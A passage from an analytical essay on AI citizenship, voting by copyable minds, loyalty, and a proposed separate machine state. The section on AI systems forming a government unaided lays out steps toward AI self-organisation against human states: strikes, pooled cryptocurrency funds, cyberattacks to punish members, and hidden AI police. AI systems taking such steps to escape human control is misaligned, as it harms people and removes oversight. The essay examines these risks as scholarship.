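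On voting, Shulman and Bostrom mainly suggest that a mind that copies itself might have to share its vote with the copies. If an AI citizen made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote. The 100,000 AI citizens in the example and their copies would still have 100,000 votes in total, however many copies they made.

Dividing one vote among all the copies of a voter removes the reason to make copies, but it disadvantages the copies themselves. One of ten copies would still have only a tenth of a vote after spending ten years in its own job and forming its own opinions, whereas a human mother keeps her whole vote when her child grows up and gets one. If the votes of deleted copies returned to the survivors, each copy would also gain influence whenever another was deleted.

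Companies would pose another difficulty because they would make most new systems but have no votes to share with them. If a newly trained system received a full vote, a company could create voters by training new systems instead of copying existing ones, or by altering a copy slightly and registering it as a new mind. If a new system received no vote, its political rights would depend entirely on who had made it.

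That is hard to reconcile with a principle that Shulman and Bostrom themselves recommend. Under this principle, two beings that work in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. They answer that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. *Propositions* would allow the law to give less political power to copies that somebody made illegally, to reduce the incentive to make them. But the copy would lose its vote because of somebody else's crime. The rule would also be easy to abuse, since a government could disenfranchise hostile voters by finding fault with how their makers registered them.

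A parliament could also reserve a fixed share of its seats for AI citizens. New Zealand has had separate seats for Māori voters since the 1860s. If AI citizens had a tenth of the seats, copying themselves would not gain them more seats, though it could still decide which group of AI systems won them. The arrangement would be simple to run, but it would write a division between humans and machines into the constitution. If AI citizens made up 98 per cent of the population, they would have good reason to object to holding only 10 per cent of the seats.

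All of these schemes assume that officials can tell which minds count as separate citizens. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and compares it to trying to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that the declaration no longer fits. The criticism has some force here, because if artificial minds could merge as easily as they divide, the number of citizens might change while officials were still compiling the electoral roll.

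### Beings with stronger claims than any human

AI citizens could have strong claims on public money even without the vote. Suppose the same country spends 200 billion dollars a year on a basic income for its 10 million human adults, or 20,000 dollars each. If 410 million AI citizens had an equal right to it, everyone would get about 480 dollars a year. A person could not live on that, though it might be enough for a machine with low running costs.

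The government could try to give everyone the same benefit instead of the same amount of money. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this would direct the payments to the minds that cost least to keep alive, because the money that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a machine running for a year.

A super-beneficiary is a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than any human. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He used it to object to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, because that view seems to require everyone to give the monster everything.

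Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which artificial minds could become super-beneficiaries. Fast hardware might let a mind think thousands of times faster than a person and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Designers might also let it feel more pleasure than humans evolved to feel. A few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal can improve that chance nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers would not have to keep that imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could even build a mind whose only wish is easily satisfied, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

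The last example is a reason to doubt some theories of well-being rather than to give the mind public money. But the other examples do not depend on utilitarianism. Anyone who thinks public aid should go where it does the most good, or where need is greatest, would have to take them seriously.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper fails to distinguish between a single mind whose claims outweigh a human's and many minds whose combined claims do. The distinction matters for policy because a limit on copying would deal with a large population of minds with modest claims, but would do nothing about a single mind with an enormous claim.

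Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the remaining 0.01 per cent. On a utilitarian calculation, this is almost as good as giving the machines everything. It could also be very good for humans, since artificial minds might make the world many orders of magnitude richer. If total resources grew a millionfold, humans would have a hundred times all that they have today. If resources grew only a hundredfold, humans would have a hundredth of what they have today. In *Propositions*, Shulman and Bostrom also consider a much larger share for existing humanity, such as 10 per cent, but they think the case for it is weaker than the case for giving everybody at least a fantastically good life.

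The compromise would last only if the majority went on respecting the minority's share. The paper suggests creating a very large majority of happy artificial minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same, which would protect people by deciding most voters' views in advance.

### Would citizenship make AI systems loyal?

Goldstein wants to bring AI systems into human politics partly to keep them from uniting, because they can fight humanity as a whole only if they act together. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because its members cannot coordinate a rush. If AI systems in France thought of themselves as French and those in Japan as Japanese, they would be less likely to band together. Goldstein would encourage these national identities by giving AI systems some political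 and legal rights within human states. He also hopes that AI systems in a democracy would be more peaceful, since democracies rarely fight each other.

Citizenship might make AI systems loyal out of self-interest. Property already gives an AI system something to lose if its country collapses, and the vote would add some influence over the laws that protect that property. But the schemes for controlling the AI vote would reduce that influence. The vote would strengthen loyalty most if AI citizens were numerous enough for parties to court them but too few to govern alone. With 1 per cent of the votes, they could not stop a determined human majority from taking their savings, and with 98 per cent they would not need human goodwill. Reserved seats might keep them between these extremes, but only as long as they accepted the arrangement.

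Loyalty could also come from a sense of national identity, which is closer to what Goldstein has in mind. People usually acquire a national identity by growing up in a country, surrounded by its language and their relatives. An AI system has no childhood, so its developer would probably have to train it to identify with a country. This fits badly with Goldstein's cultural alignment, which takes a system's goals as given. A developer who could reliably train a system to be loyal to France could probably also train it not to attack people. Two copies of the same model in Paris and Tokyo might also feel closer to each other than to their fellow citizens. If AI systems did become loyal to their countries, they might fight for them in wars between humans.

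Those who train AI voters could influence how they vote, and a similar concern about human voters is much older. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voting by arguing that very poor people would vote as others told them to. The secret ballot was a better solution, because a landlord could still threaten his tenants but could no longer check how they had voted.

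The secret ballot would not protect an AI voter from the company that made it. Before polling day, the company could give a copy of the system a mock ballot and see which candidate it chose. If the company disliked the answer, it could adjust the system and try again. A law against retraining citizens without their consent would stop the company from altering existing voters, but it would still shape the opinions of every new one. Political parties would also have a strong interest in shaping new voters' opinions, and limits on campaign spending would have to include money spent on training AI systems.

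Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to support human privileges. Many people would object to parents who used genetic engineering to give a child particular loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give an AI system some preferences, so there may be no natural default. They add that an artificial mind might lack the hidden conflicting desires that an engineered child could suffer from.

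This reply is only about whether the engineering wrongs the artificial mind. The other citizens are still denied a fair election if the winning side manufactured its majority, even if every AI voter is perfectly content.

### The comparison with immigrants

Harari thinks most AI systems will be loyal to somebody abroad. In a January 2026 talk in Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told political and business leaders that every country would soon face an immigration crisis. The immigrants would be millions of AI systems that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. Some would bring benefits as doctors and teachers, and some would work as border guards to keep human immigrants out.

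Harari said that opponents of human immigration usually argue that immigrants take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. He was not sure these claims were true of all human immigrants, but thought they would definitely be true of AI. He expected AI systems to be loyal to a company or government overseas, most probably in China or the United States.

His point about jobs is reasonable, but comparing AI systems to immigrants understates how much they differ. An immigrant who takes a job also rents a home and buys food, which creates work for others. An AI system spends mainly on computing and energy, and one successful system can fill any number of similar jobs at once.

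The comparison with immigrants is weaker on culture. Immigrants may arrive knowing little of the local language or customs, while an AI system may already have learned from a large amount of the country's own writing. An AI system could still change the culture, especially in a small country that relied on systems trained mostly on English, but its influence would be more like that of imported films and websites than that of immigrants.

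Harari is most persuasive about loyalty, but immigrants are a poor comparison here too. A company can change how its AI system behaves in every country on the same day, which no government can do to its emigrants. That makes the system more like the local branch of a foreign company, which governments can already deal with by refusing a licence, requiring local ownership or blocking payments. A government could also run a model on its own computers, where the foreign developer could no longer alter it, though any loyalties from its original training would remain.

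The comparison also leaves out the interests of the immigrants, who may be escaping poverty or persecution. A state has to weigh those interests against its own. Harari says that AI systems have no minds and that there is no evidence they can feel anything, so by his account they have no such interests and are more like imported goods that can act on their own. If he is wrong about their minds, the comparison works better, but it then supports offering them a path to citizenship as well as guarding the border.

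El HuffPost's *Noah Harari hiela Davos con su reflexión más provocadora* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had used the phrase "AI immigrants" earlier the same month to mean robots that would do jobs people no longer want, such as factory work. Huang's immigrants sound like the guest workers West Germany recruited for their labour in the 1950s and 1960s, with no plan to make them citizens. Many of them stayed, and Germany spent decades deciding what it owed them.

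Later in the session, Harari compared AI to mercenaries. In a story he called part myth and part history, the British king Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon soldiers to fight his enemies, and they took over his country once they saw how weak it was. The mercenary comparison fits military AI better than the immigrant comparison, and it calls for a different policy. A country can make immigrants more loyal by letting them settle and vote, but citizenship would not have corrected Vortigern's mistake, which was to depend on soldiers he could not control.

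### An AI underclass, an AI elite or parallel communities

Many artificial minds could be citizens with equal legal rights and still be desperately poor. Bostrom and Shulman describe how a single unusually compliant mind could become an enormous exploited class by agreeing to terms that others refuse and copying itself to meet employers' demand for more workers like it. Requiring an AI system's consent to employment would not help, because every copy would have consented. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that informed consent cannot reliably protect AI systems, even ones as intelligent as an adult human.

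Members of this class might also have very short lives, because an employer could replace them as soon as a better model appeared. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that minds capable of living for centuries would have a particularly strong claim to public help, because they would lose so much by dying young.

Goldstein warns that if people treat AI systems as inferior and unworthy of moral concern, negotiations between humans and AI could come to resemble the worst ethnic conflicts. He cites research suggesting that groups who have lived together peacefully may turn to violence when an established status hierarchy begins to break down and people fear for their position. Rapid gains in AI ability could cause such fear. Politicians might also blame AI systems for unemployment and campaign against them to distract voters. Scapegoats are usually weak, but human-level AI might be able to fight back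 against a government that targeted it.

The most capable systems might instead form an elite, even without votes. Harari imagined a financial system too complicated for any human to understand. People would be like horses that can see gold coins change hands but have no idea what a sale is. Elected ministers would still sign the laws, but they would have to rely on AI advisers to explain what the laws did. Bostrom and Shulman would adapt some rights to prevent this kind of dominance. They compare limiting the speech of a superhumanly persuasive AI system to campaign finance laws that limit what billionaires can do with their money.

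Shulman and Bostrom point out that artificial minds might differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Some AI systems could therefore form an elite while others formed an underclass. The newest might run large companies while millions of older ones did routine work for barely enough to pay for their computers. Human shareholders could be close to the top and human workers close to the bottom. A displaced clerk might then have more in common politically with an outdated AI system than with a rich human, which would make a war between united humans and united AI systems less likely.

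In a system of parallel communities, humans and AI systems would live under one government but keep separate institutions for many of their own affairs, as religious communities in the Ottoman Empire had their own courts for matters such as marriage. An AI court could settle a dispute between two AI-run companies in seconds, without human judges having to keep up. Cases involving both humans and AI systems would be harder to assign to a court, since each side might distrust the other's judges.

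The AI community's politics would also affect humans. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if revolutions and seizures of property happened at historical rates, but sped up to match digital life, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. An AI society that thought a thousand times faster than people and had one revolution per century of its own time would have one about every five weeks of human time. People who owned shares in AI companies or depended on a data centre for their income could lose everything each time. Separate institutions would therefore protect people only if the AI community was far more stable than human societies have been.

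### What people believe and what is true

Whether voters would accept AI citizens depends a good deal on whether they think AI can feel. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) cites a 2023 report from the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which found that many people think AI could never be conscious. That view would rule out the moral case for AI citizenship, but not Goldstein's argument that citizenship might keep the peace.

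*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) collects forecasts from experts, and those who agreed to be named include Goldstein, Salib and the philosopher David Chalmers. Specialists may be good judges of what is possible, but they are a poor guide to what an electorate would accept, particularly when some of them have proposed AI rights themselves.

The public could be wrong in either direction. Fernandez and colleagues cross what society believes about AI consciousness with whether AI is in fact conscious, which gives four possible futures:

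| | AI is conscious | AI is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Society believes it is** | True positive: people rightly give AI moral consideration | False positive: people give moral consideration to something that cannot benefit from it |
| **Society believes it is not** | False negative: people wrongly disregard beings that can suffer | True negative: people rightly treat AI as having no experiences |

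"AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions: Four Futures" considers four futures, which differ in whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. It assesses each for AI suffering, human loss of power, international instability and human depravity. It concludes that the worst future is one in which society wrongly believes AI is not conscious, followed by one in which society wrongly believes it is. It recommends that nobody set out to build conscious AI, and that researchers try to reduce the uncertainty about whether AI will be conscious and whether people will believe it is.

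As the grid shows, public agreement would not settle the question. But the grid simplifies a great deal, since a society can be divided and some AI systems might be conscious while others are not. Two countries could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Fernandez and colleagues expect such disagreements to contribute to international instability in the false negative future. They expect more trouble from competition over resources in futures where people believe that AI is conscious.

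The true positive, in which AI systems are conscious and everyone knows it, also presents difficulties. The systems' claims to welfare and the vote are then at their strongest, and the problems of copying remain. Even the true negative, in which the systems are not conscious and everyone knows it, could be dangerous, because a misaligned system can resist its owner without having feelings.

The ranking makes sense if the main concern is suffering, which could be immense if people mistreated very large numbers of conscious systems. Voting rights may call for a different ranking. A society that fears a false negative can forbid cruelty to AI systems without letting them vote, just as it does with children and animals. If it later finds that the systems feel nothing, it can repeal the protection. Taking the vote away from an AI majority would be much harder, because that majority could vote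 against the change whether or not it was conscious.

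## A separate state for machines

Besides citizenship in existing countries, Goldstein suggests that humanity could voluntarily create a physical state for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. He discusses the idea in only a few sentences and leaves open what political institutions the state would have. He says political scientists and AI safety researchers have neglected that question.

Goldstein sees two purposes for a machine state, whose members would be artificial minds. It would have a border that both sides could recognise, and it could have a democratic government, which might make war with human democracies less likely.

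### What the border is for

AI systems run in data centres scattered across many countries, some of them inside large cities. If the police seized one of these after a dispute, AI systems elsewhere would have trouble telling whether this was a local matter or the start of a general attack. People would have the same trouble if AI systems took over a power station. Goldstein fears that without a territory for AI there may be no stable arrangement in which each side controls its own resources. A machine state would provide an obvious line, and nobody could easily mistake a move across it for something else. (Such lines can also help to limit a war once it has begun.)

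Antarctica suits a separate machine state because the sea surrounds it. Goldstein quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that water is a conspicuous boundary, whereas any line across the middle of an island would be unstable. Antarctica also has no permanent human population to relocate.

The border would do little unless most of what the AI systems valued lay behind it. A system that kept one copy in Antarctica and nine on rented computers in Virginia would lose little if people captured the Antarctic copy. People could also attack the other nine without crossing the border.

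Drawing a border can also lead to war. Britain partitioned India in August 1947, and within months India and Pakistan were fighting over Kashmir. An ocean between humans and machines would leave less to dispute than a border through inhabited mountains, but the two sides could still quarrel over satellites, undersea cables and computers abroad.

### The evidence for a democratic peace

Democracies almost never go to war with each other, a finding known as the democratic peace, but they have fought many wars against other kinds of government. The democratic peace might therefore protect a democratic machine state from war with human democracies, but not with other governments.

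Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace*, a research brief from Stanford University, accepts the pattern but notes that it took extensive research to conclude that democracy is the cause. EBSCO's *Democratic peace theory* lists some objections. Democracies may not have existed long enough to prove the theory, and researchers define democracy in different ways. A rival theory attributes the peace to capitalism. Many democracies trade heavily with each other, so trade might explain the peace just as well as elections do.

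*Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) finds that a hidden cause could explain the whole pattern only if it were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. If 2 per cent of other pairs had it, for example, 94 per cent of democratic pairs would need to have it, and trade is spread far more evenly than that.

This is strong evidence about human democracies, but the test can detect only causes that are more common in one kind of pair than in the other. Every government in the data had human voters, so the data cannot show whether democracy would still produce peace without them.

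Goldstein adds that the democratic peace also applies to civil wars, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Hamburg research institute GIGA describes a review of 66 cross-national studies that found only a modest calming effect. Durable liberal democracies tended to be peaceful, while hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, were more prone to conflict. A new machine democracy would not yet be durable, and it might be closer to a hybrid regime in its first years.

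### Would machine voters keep the peace?

Whether the finding carries over depends on why democracies keep the peace, which scholars still dispute. One explanation, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that checks and balances make it hard to start a war. The World (2021) points out that starting one should be doubly hard when the potential enemy faces the same obstacles. Checks and balances help partly by slowing the decision, which gives diplomats time to settle the dispute. But a parliament of AI systems might debate a war, hear the opposition and vote within a minute. Its constitution could require a thirty-day wait, though the human side would have to trust the AI government not to prepare an attack in the meantime.

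Kant also thought that citizens would hesitate to vote for a war because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. An AI citizen with a recent backup abroad would lose only a day's memories if it were destroyed. It could also lose its computers and savings, but a human soldier risks death.

This restraint on war could also weaken in human democracies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If human democracies used AI systems to fight, their voters would have less to lose from a war. A machine state would never have needed human citizens, so its elections would give it no reason to care what happened to people.

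Elections restrain a government only if some voters disagree with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* points out that copies of one AI system would share essentially the same interests. Suppose each of 101 voters has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a war. The chance of a majority for war is about 2 per cent if they decide independently, but 40 per cent, however many vote, if they are copies that always reach the same conclusion.

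Goldstein recommends building AI systems with many different architectures to make it harder for them to unite against humanity. This variety would also make their elections more worthwhile, but it might make the state harder to govern. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*, which reports on Goldstein's work, notes that things could get messy if different generations of AI were not aligned with each other. AI systems might see about as much reason to share a single state as all humans would.

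Human voters would also have to see the machine state as a democracy. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports survey experiments in which people read about a potential military target that either was or was not a democracy. In Brazil and Germany, with about 3,000 respondents each, support for an attack was lower when the target was a democracy, and the difference was statistically significant. But many people think that AI could never be conscious. They may regard an election among AI systems as a computer counting its own output, and a politician who wanted a war would encourage that view.

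All this makes democracy a sensible choice for a machine state, if only because a dictatorship would face even fewer restraints. It is much weaker evidence that a democratic machine state would leave people alone.

### How AI systems could form a government unaided

AI systems might not wait for people to offer them a state. Goldstein asks how much government they would need to become a serious rival to human states, and answers that they need only make enough decisions together to gather the necessary power. Each step on his path from strikes to taxation faces an obstacle:

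| Step | What AI systems might do | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Refuse to work for the companies that employ them | A company could go back to a saved copy that was still willing to work |
| Pooled funds | Pay jointly for research that makes all of them more capable | Systems that are property have no money of their own |
| Collective decisions | Hold online polls and adopt a voting rule | Some systems could copy themselves to win the vote |
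| Mutual protection | Pay for police to defend them against dangerous humans and AI systems | Governments rarely tolerate private armies |
| Taxation | Force every AI system to contribute | Systems could hide their money or move |

Pooling money is difficult even for AI systems that have some. Suppose a research project costs 1,000 dollars and would be worth 3 dollars to each of 1,000 systems. If each pays a dollar, each gains 2 dollars. But a system that keeps its dollar while the others pay gains nearly 3, so each may leave the others to pay. Human governments solve this problem by taxing people. Copies that cared only about a shared goal would not have the problem, because they would not care which copy held the dollar. A million copies of one system might therefore act like a government from the start, while a mixed population might never organize anything beyond strikes.

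Goldstein thinks digital technology would help with several of the steps. AI systems could pool money in cryptocurrencies, beyond the reach of human banks, and use cyberattacks to punish members that broke the rules. They would not need courtrooms, prisons or even a territory.

The protection step resembles another argument by Robert Nozick, who imagined people without a government hiring private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate a territory and becomes a minimal state. AI police would find it harder to start, because the places where AI systems run already have governments. Goldstein suggests that the AI police might grow until they could resist attacks by small human states. A large state would probably notice them well before that, though a force that worked only through computer networks would be easier to hide than an army. Goldstein's other routes to an AI government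 are very large AI corporations, which could gather resources legally, and civil war in a weak state.

An AI government would increase some risks for people and reduce others. It would make AI systems a better-organised opponent, which is why Goldstein also considers encouraging them to identify with human states instead. But without a government, treaties with AI systems would be hard to make. If a hundred groups of AI systems each acted for themselves, a promise from one would not bind the others, and a single group could start a war that the rest did not want. An AI government might be able to stop such a war. Whether this benefit is worth having a stronger rival depends on how hostile the government would be, which people would have to judge before they helped to create it.

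### Would it count as a state?

Lawyers usually start with the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Starr's *New countries should rent land—not buy it* applies these criteria to people who want to found countries, and says that an online community meets none of them.

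A machine state would have the least trouble with government, since its members could follow rules and keep records at least as well as people do. The population requirement would be harder to meet, because nobody needed to ask whether a population had to be human when the convention was written, and a court might now say that it does. The population would also have to be permanent. If a million AI systems could leave over a data link in an afternoon and come back the next day, it would be hard to count the state's residents.

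Goldstein's example faces a territorial problem because the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 freezes existing claims to the continent and forbids new ones. One large region, Marie Byrd Land, is unclaimed, but Starr warns that this does not make it available. More than fifty countries belong to the treaty, and he expects them to refuse to recognise any state founded in breach of it. The members could change the treaty, but every country with voting rights would have to agree. These include the United States, Russia and China, as well as seven countries with claims of their own.

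Some lawyers think a state exists once it meets the four criteria, while others think it also needs recognition from existing states. Either way, a machine state would need recognition in practice. Without it, other governments would have no duty to respect the border, so the border would not serve its purpose.

Starr proposes that founders rent land instead. An existing country would keep its title to an uninhabited piece of land and, by treaty, lease the new state the right to govern it. His main precedent is the Lateran Treaty of 1929, by which Italy and the Holy See created Vatican City. He warns against settling for a self-governing zone inside another country, because the host can take back the zone's autonomy, as Britain did when it suspended the elected government of the Turks and Caicos Islands in 2009.

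He does not discuss machines, but a lease might suit them. One willing country could lease them land, such as a desert, without reopening the Antarctic Treaty. A commenter on the essay asks what would stop the landlord from waiting until the tenants had built everything and then taking it. AI systems would have reason to worry about this too, and might refuse to put anything valuable there if they were too weak to resist. If they were strong, the landlord might never get its land back.

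### Islands that people hand over to AI

Several human projects sound like machine states but have little to do with them. Sensay Island in the Philippines has had the most attention. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025) reported that the British AI company Sensay had bought the island, which covers about 3.4 square kilometres, to experiment with government by AI. A year later, McBride's CNN report *He declared a new country governed by AI* was more cautious. The founder, Dan Thomson, said he had a lease and development rights but did not respond when CNN asked him to confirm his documents.

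A council of chatbots modelled on historical figures, including Winston Churchill, Eleanor Roosevelt and Marcus Aurelius, is supposed to run the island. Human "e-residents" will send in proposals, the chatbots will discuss them and vote, and people will carry out the decisions. According to To Vima's *Can AI Rule An Island?*, nine elected residents will be able to overturn the council's decisions. About 12,000 people have registered interest, but the only person living on the island is a groundskeeper.

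No country recognises Sensay Island, and the project would struggle to meet most of the Montevideo criteria. The more important difference from a machine state is that its intended citizens are human. The chatbots are meant to govern people, and nobody set up the island to give the chatbots a home or protect their interests. Alondra Nelson, of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, told McBride that the project's founding principles are deeply anti-democratic because one founder and one company are behind it. Thomson answered that residents can nominate replacements for council members and vote on them.

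Albania has given an AI system an advisory role at ministerial level, which is also a case of people using AI to govern people. So is Harari's "AI-state", in which companies run by AI rule a human population. Thomson's plans overlap with Goldstein's path in that he expects the AI council to get its own bank cards and crypto wallets one day, so that it can hire contractors without waiting for people to obey it. An AI government with money and staff would have some of what it needs to start acting for itself.

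### Electricity, chips and cables

People need land for food, water and somewhere to live, while AI systems need it mainly for computers and power stations. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw roughly a gigawatt, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. If each AI citizen needed a kilowatt, one such data centre could run a million of them.

Antarctica would be a poor place for a machine state. Its largest research station, McMurdo, uses only a few megawatts. Generating a gigawatt from diesel would take about 6 million litres a day, so a tanker carrying 50 million litres would last about eight days, and sea ice blocks the ports for much of the year. Reactors would make more sense, but somebody would have to ship them in and build them. Antarctica has coal, but an international agreement bans mining it. It also has strong winds, and cold air for cooling. Research stations there depend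 on satellite links, which could carry far less data than the cables that serve an ordinary data centre.

AI systems might still accept places that people would not. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) expected fully automated companies to leave population centres for cheaper sites that were too hot, cold, dry, poisonous or remote for humans. A desert with gas or year-round sunshine would fit that description better than the South Pole.

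A new machine state would depend on people for some time, wherever it was. Its chips would come from factories in Taiwan and elsewhere that use equipment from a few suppliers. Human technicians would have to build and repair its power stations until robots could do the work, and they would be a small foreign minority in a country not designed for them. They would need the government's protection, or at least a reliable way to return home.

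This dependence would let people put pressure on the state without attacking it. A fuel blockade could shut down a diesel-powered data centre within weeks. A chip embargo would take longer, since even if a fifth of the chips failed each year, about half would still be working after three years. The machine state would see both as ways for foreigners to shut it down, and would have good reason to stockpile fuel and learn to make its own chips. It would have less reason to resent its dependence if people needed something from it in return. If people relied on its medicines, for example, a blockade would hurt both sides. Salib and Goldstein hope trade will keep the peace in this way.

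### Inspection and growth behind the border

People would want to know whether the machine state was building weapons or more powerful AI. The Antarctic Treaty is a useful precedent, since it lets observers from its leading members inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. Inspectors could count computers and measure their electricity use, but they could not tell from this whether the computers were forecasting the weather or training a new system to plan cyberattacks. They would need access to the software to find out, and an AI system might regard an inspection of its software much as a person would regard an inspection of her thoughts.

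A treaty could limit the state's electricity instead, which would be easier to check because large data centres give off a lot of heat. But the same limit would restrict the state less as AI systems became more efficient. If the computing needed for the same work halved every year, a state that stayed at one gigawatt could do about a thousand times as much work after ten years.

The border could make people less safe by protecting a rival while it grew. If a machine economy began at 1 per cent of the size of the human economy and doubled every year, while the human economy doubled every three years, the machine economy would catch up in about ten years. AI systems might also grow quickly inside human countries, but there a government could tax them, refuse planning permission for new data centres or switch off existing ones. A government that respected the border would have given up those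 powers over the machine state.

Elsewhere in his paper, Goldstein notes that some bargains fail because the thing on offer would make one side stronger. His example is the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where holding the high ground would give either side a decisive advantage. He applies the point to off switches and to an AI right to self-improvement, but it also applies to a territory full of power stations. The best-known fictional machine nation, Zero One in *The Animatrix* (2003), out-produces the human nations, which blockade it and then go to war.

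A smaller territory with little power of its own would be less threatening to humans, but AI systems would have less reason to move there. A machine state would need a size that satisfies both sides and continues to do so as technology changes. A lease that came up for renewal every few years would allow for changes, but each renewal could also lead to a dispute.

### Who would move and who would stay

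An AI system could move to the machine state by sending a copy of itself. If the original stayed behind, its owner would keep the equipment and the worker but face a competitor with the same skills. Companies would call this theft of their software, while the machine state might call it asylum. Before the American Civil War, northern states and Canada sheltered people who had escaped from slavery, and demands for their return caused bitter political disputes for decades.

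Governments already disagree about the legal status of AI systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* contrasts Saudi Arabia, which gave a robot "citizenship" in 2017, with Utah, which refuses to recognise AI personhood, and predicts further conflicts between jurisdictions. The Saudi decision had little practical effect, but a machine state that issued passports would force every other country to decide whether to treat a visiting AI system as a foreign citizen or as stolen software.

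Many AI systems would probably prefer to stay in human societies. Some would want to help people, and others would earn more near their customers. Developers could also train their systems to want to stay, which would make it hard to know how much weight to give an AI system's choice. Even with a machine state, human societies would therefore still have to settle questions of ownership, contracts and voting for every AI system that remained.

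If AI systems could freely choose whether to move to a machine state, those that got on worst with people would be the most likely to leave. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems are hostile to humans, and that all of them leave along with a tenth of the 900 friendly ones. Human countries would then have no hostile systems, but more than half of the machine state's 190 citizens would be hostile. If the state were a democracy, that majority would control its government.

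Forcing every AI system to move would avoid this, because the friendly ones would outnumber the hostile ones nine to one. But it would also deport systems that had done nothing wrong, deprive people of their help and give the friendly ones a grievance.

### Separation in space

Moravec described a more complete separation in his book *Robot* (1998), which reuses much of his 1993 essay. In his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he distinguishes "tame" superintelligences, which would support people on Earth for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human control, and he thinks the future belongs to the wild ones.

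In Moravec's scenario, Earth would be reserved for humans and tame machines. Robot companies would do all the work, and people would live on the taxes these companies paid. Only people could vote, and Moravec has few qualms about keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers can build a robot to enjoy it. Each company's software would contain the law, including clauses requiring law-abiding companies to act together against any that broke it. People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines would have to leave the planet. They would give up their vote, their income and their legal standing as humans, and receive enough money to set up a home in space. Moravec suggests that voters might let such a person leave one copy behind, altered so that it preferred to stay. The same option might appeal to an AI system that could not decide whether to emigrate.

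In Moravec's account, companies would have their own reasons to move to space: taxes on large and dangerous facilities would be high on Earth, while space offers sunlight, raw materials and room for risky experiments. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) describes his robot corporations mining asteroids and building factories there. A small "seed" colony could use local materials to make everything it needed, including more robots. One tonne of machinery that doubled every year would grow to about a billion tonnes after thirty years.

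As long as the parent company on Earth stayed in business, it could give orders to its research division in space. If it went bankrupt, the division would be left without supervision. Moravec, quoted by Elon University, calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He refers to these former company divisions, along with former humans, as Exes. They would redesign themselves as they pleased, and the laws in their software would matter less and less.

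The Exes have no common government, agreed border or elections, so there would be no machine state to deal with. Moravec expects them to settle most conflicts by compromise, partly because very long-lived beings have reason to protect their reputations. But he also expects any that fall behind to be "eaten" by their neighbours. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the moon or an asteroid as territory, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A government could therefore be answerable for an orphaned colony it could not reach.

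Putting a machine state in space would remove some causes of conflict. AI systems in the asteroid belt would not compete with people for farmland or power stations, and they would not need land in Antarctica. But people could not easily inspect them, cut off their fuel or sell them anything they needed. Without that trade, Salib and Goldstein's reason for expecting peace would no longer apply.

Moravec thought of adapting the companies' built-in laws so that the tame machines would defend Earth against the wild ones, but he did not expect this to work indefinitely. The mailing-list post *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* (Fehlinger, 2001) quotes the book's warning that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", because something from space will eventually "come back to bite". This alarmed Moravec less than it would most readers, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children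 and thought that people should eventually make way for them.

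## Why humans and machines might go to war

Humans and machines could have incompatible goals and never fight. Employers and unions disagree about wages every year, and most of their disputes end in a deal because a long strike would hurt both. Anyone who argues that war is likely therefore has to explain why the two sides would fail to reach a deal, as well as why their goals conflict.

Goldstein takes his explanation from research on wars between states. He defines war broadly, as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve some goal, so a campaign of sabotage by scattered AI systems could count.

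### The bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, the political scientist whom Barnett cites, gives the standard account of why bargaining fails. He begins with the puzzle that wars keep happening although everyone knows they are costly. If two sides can foresee roughly how a war would go, they could agree on a similar outcome beforehand and avoid the cost of fighting. He imagines two parties who can either agree on how to divide 100 dollars or pay 20 dollars each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least 31.

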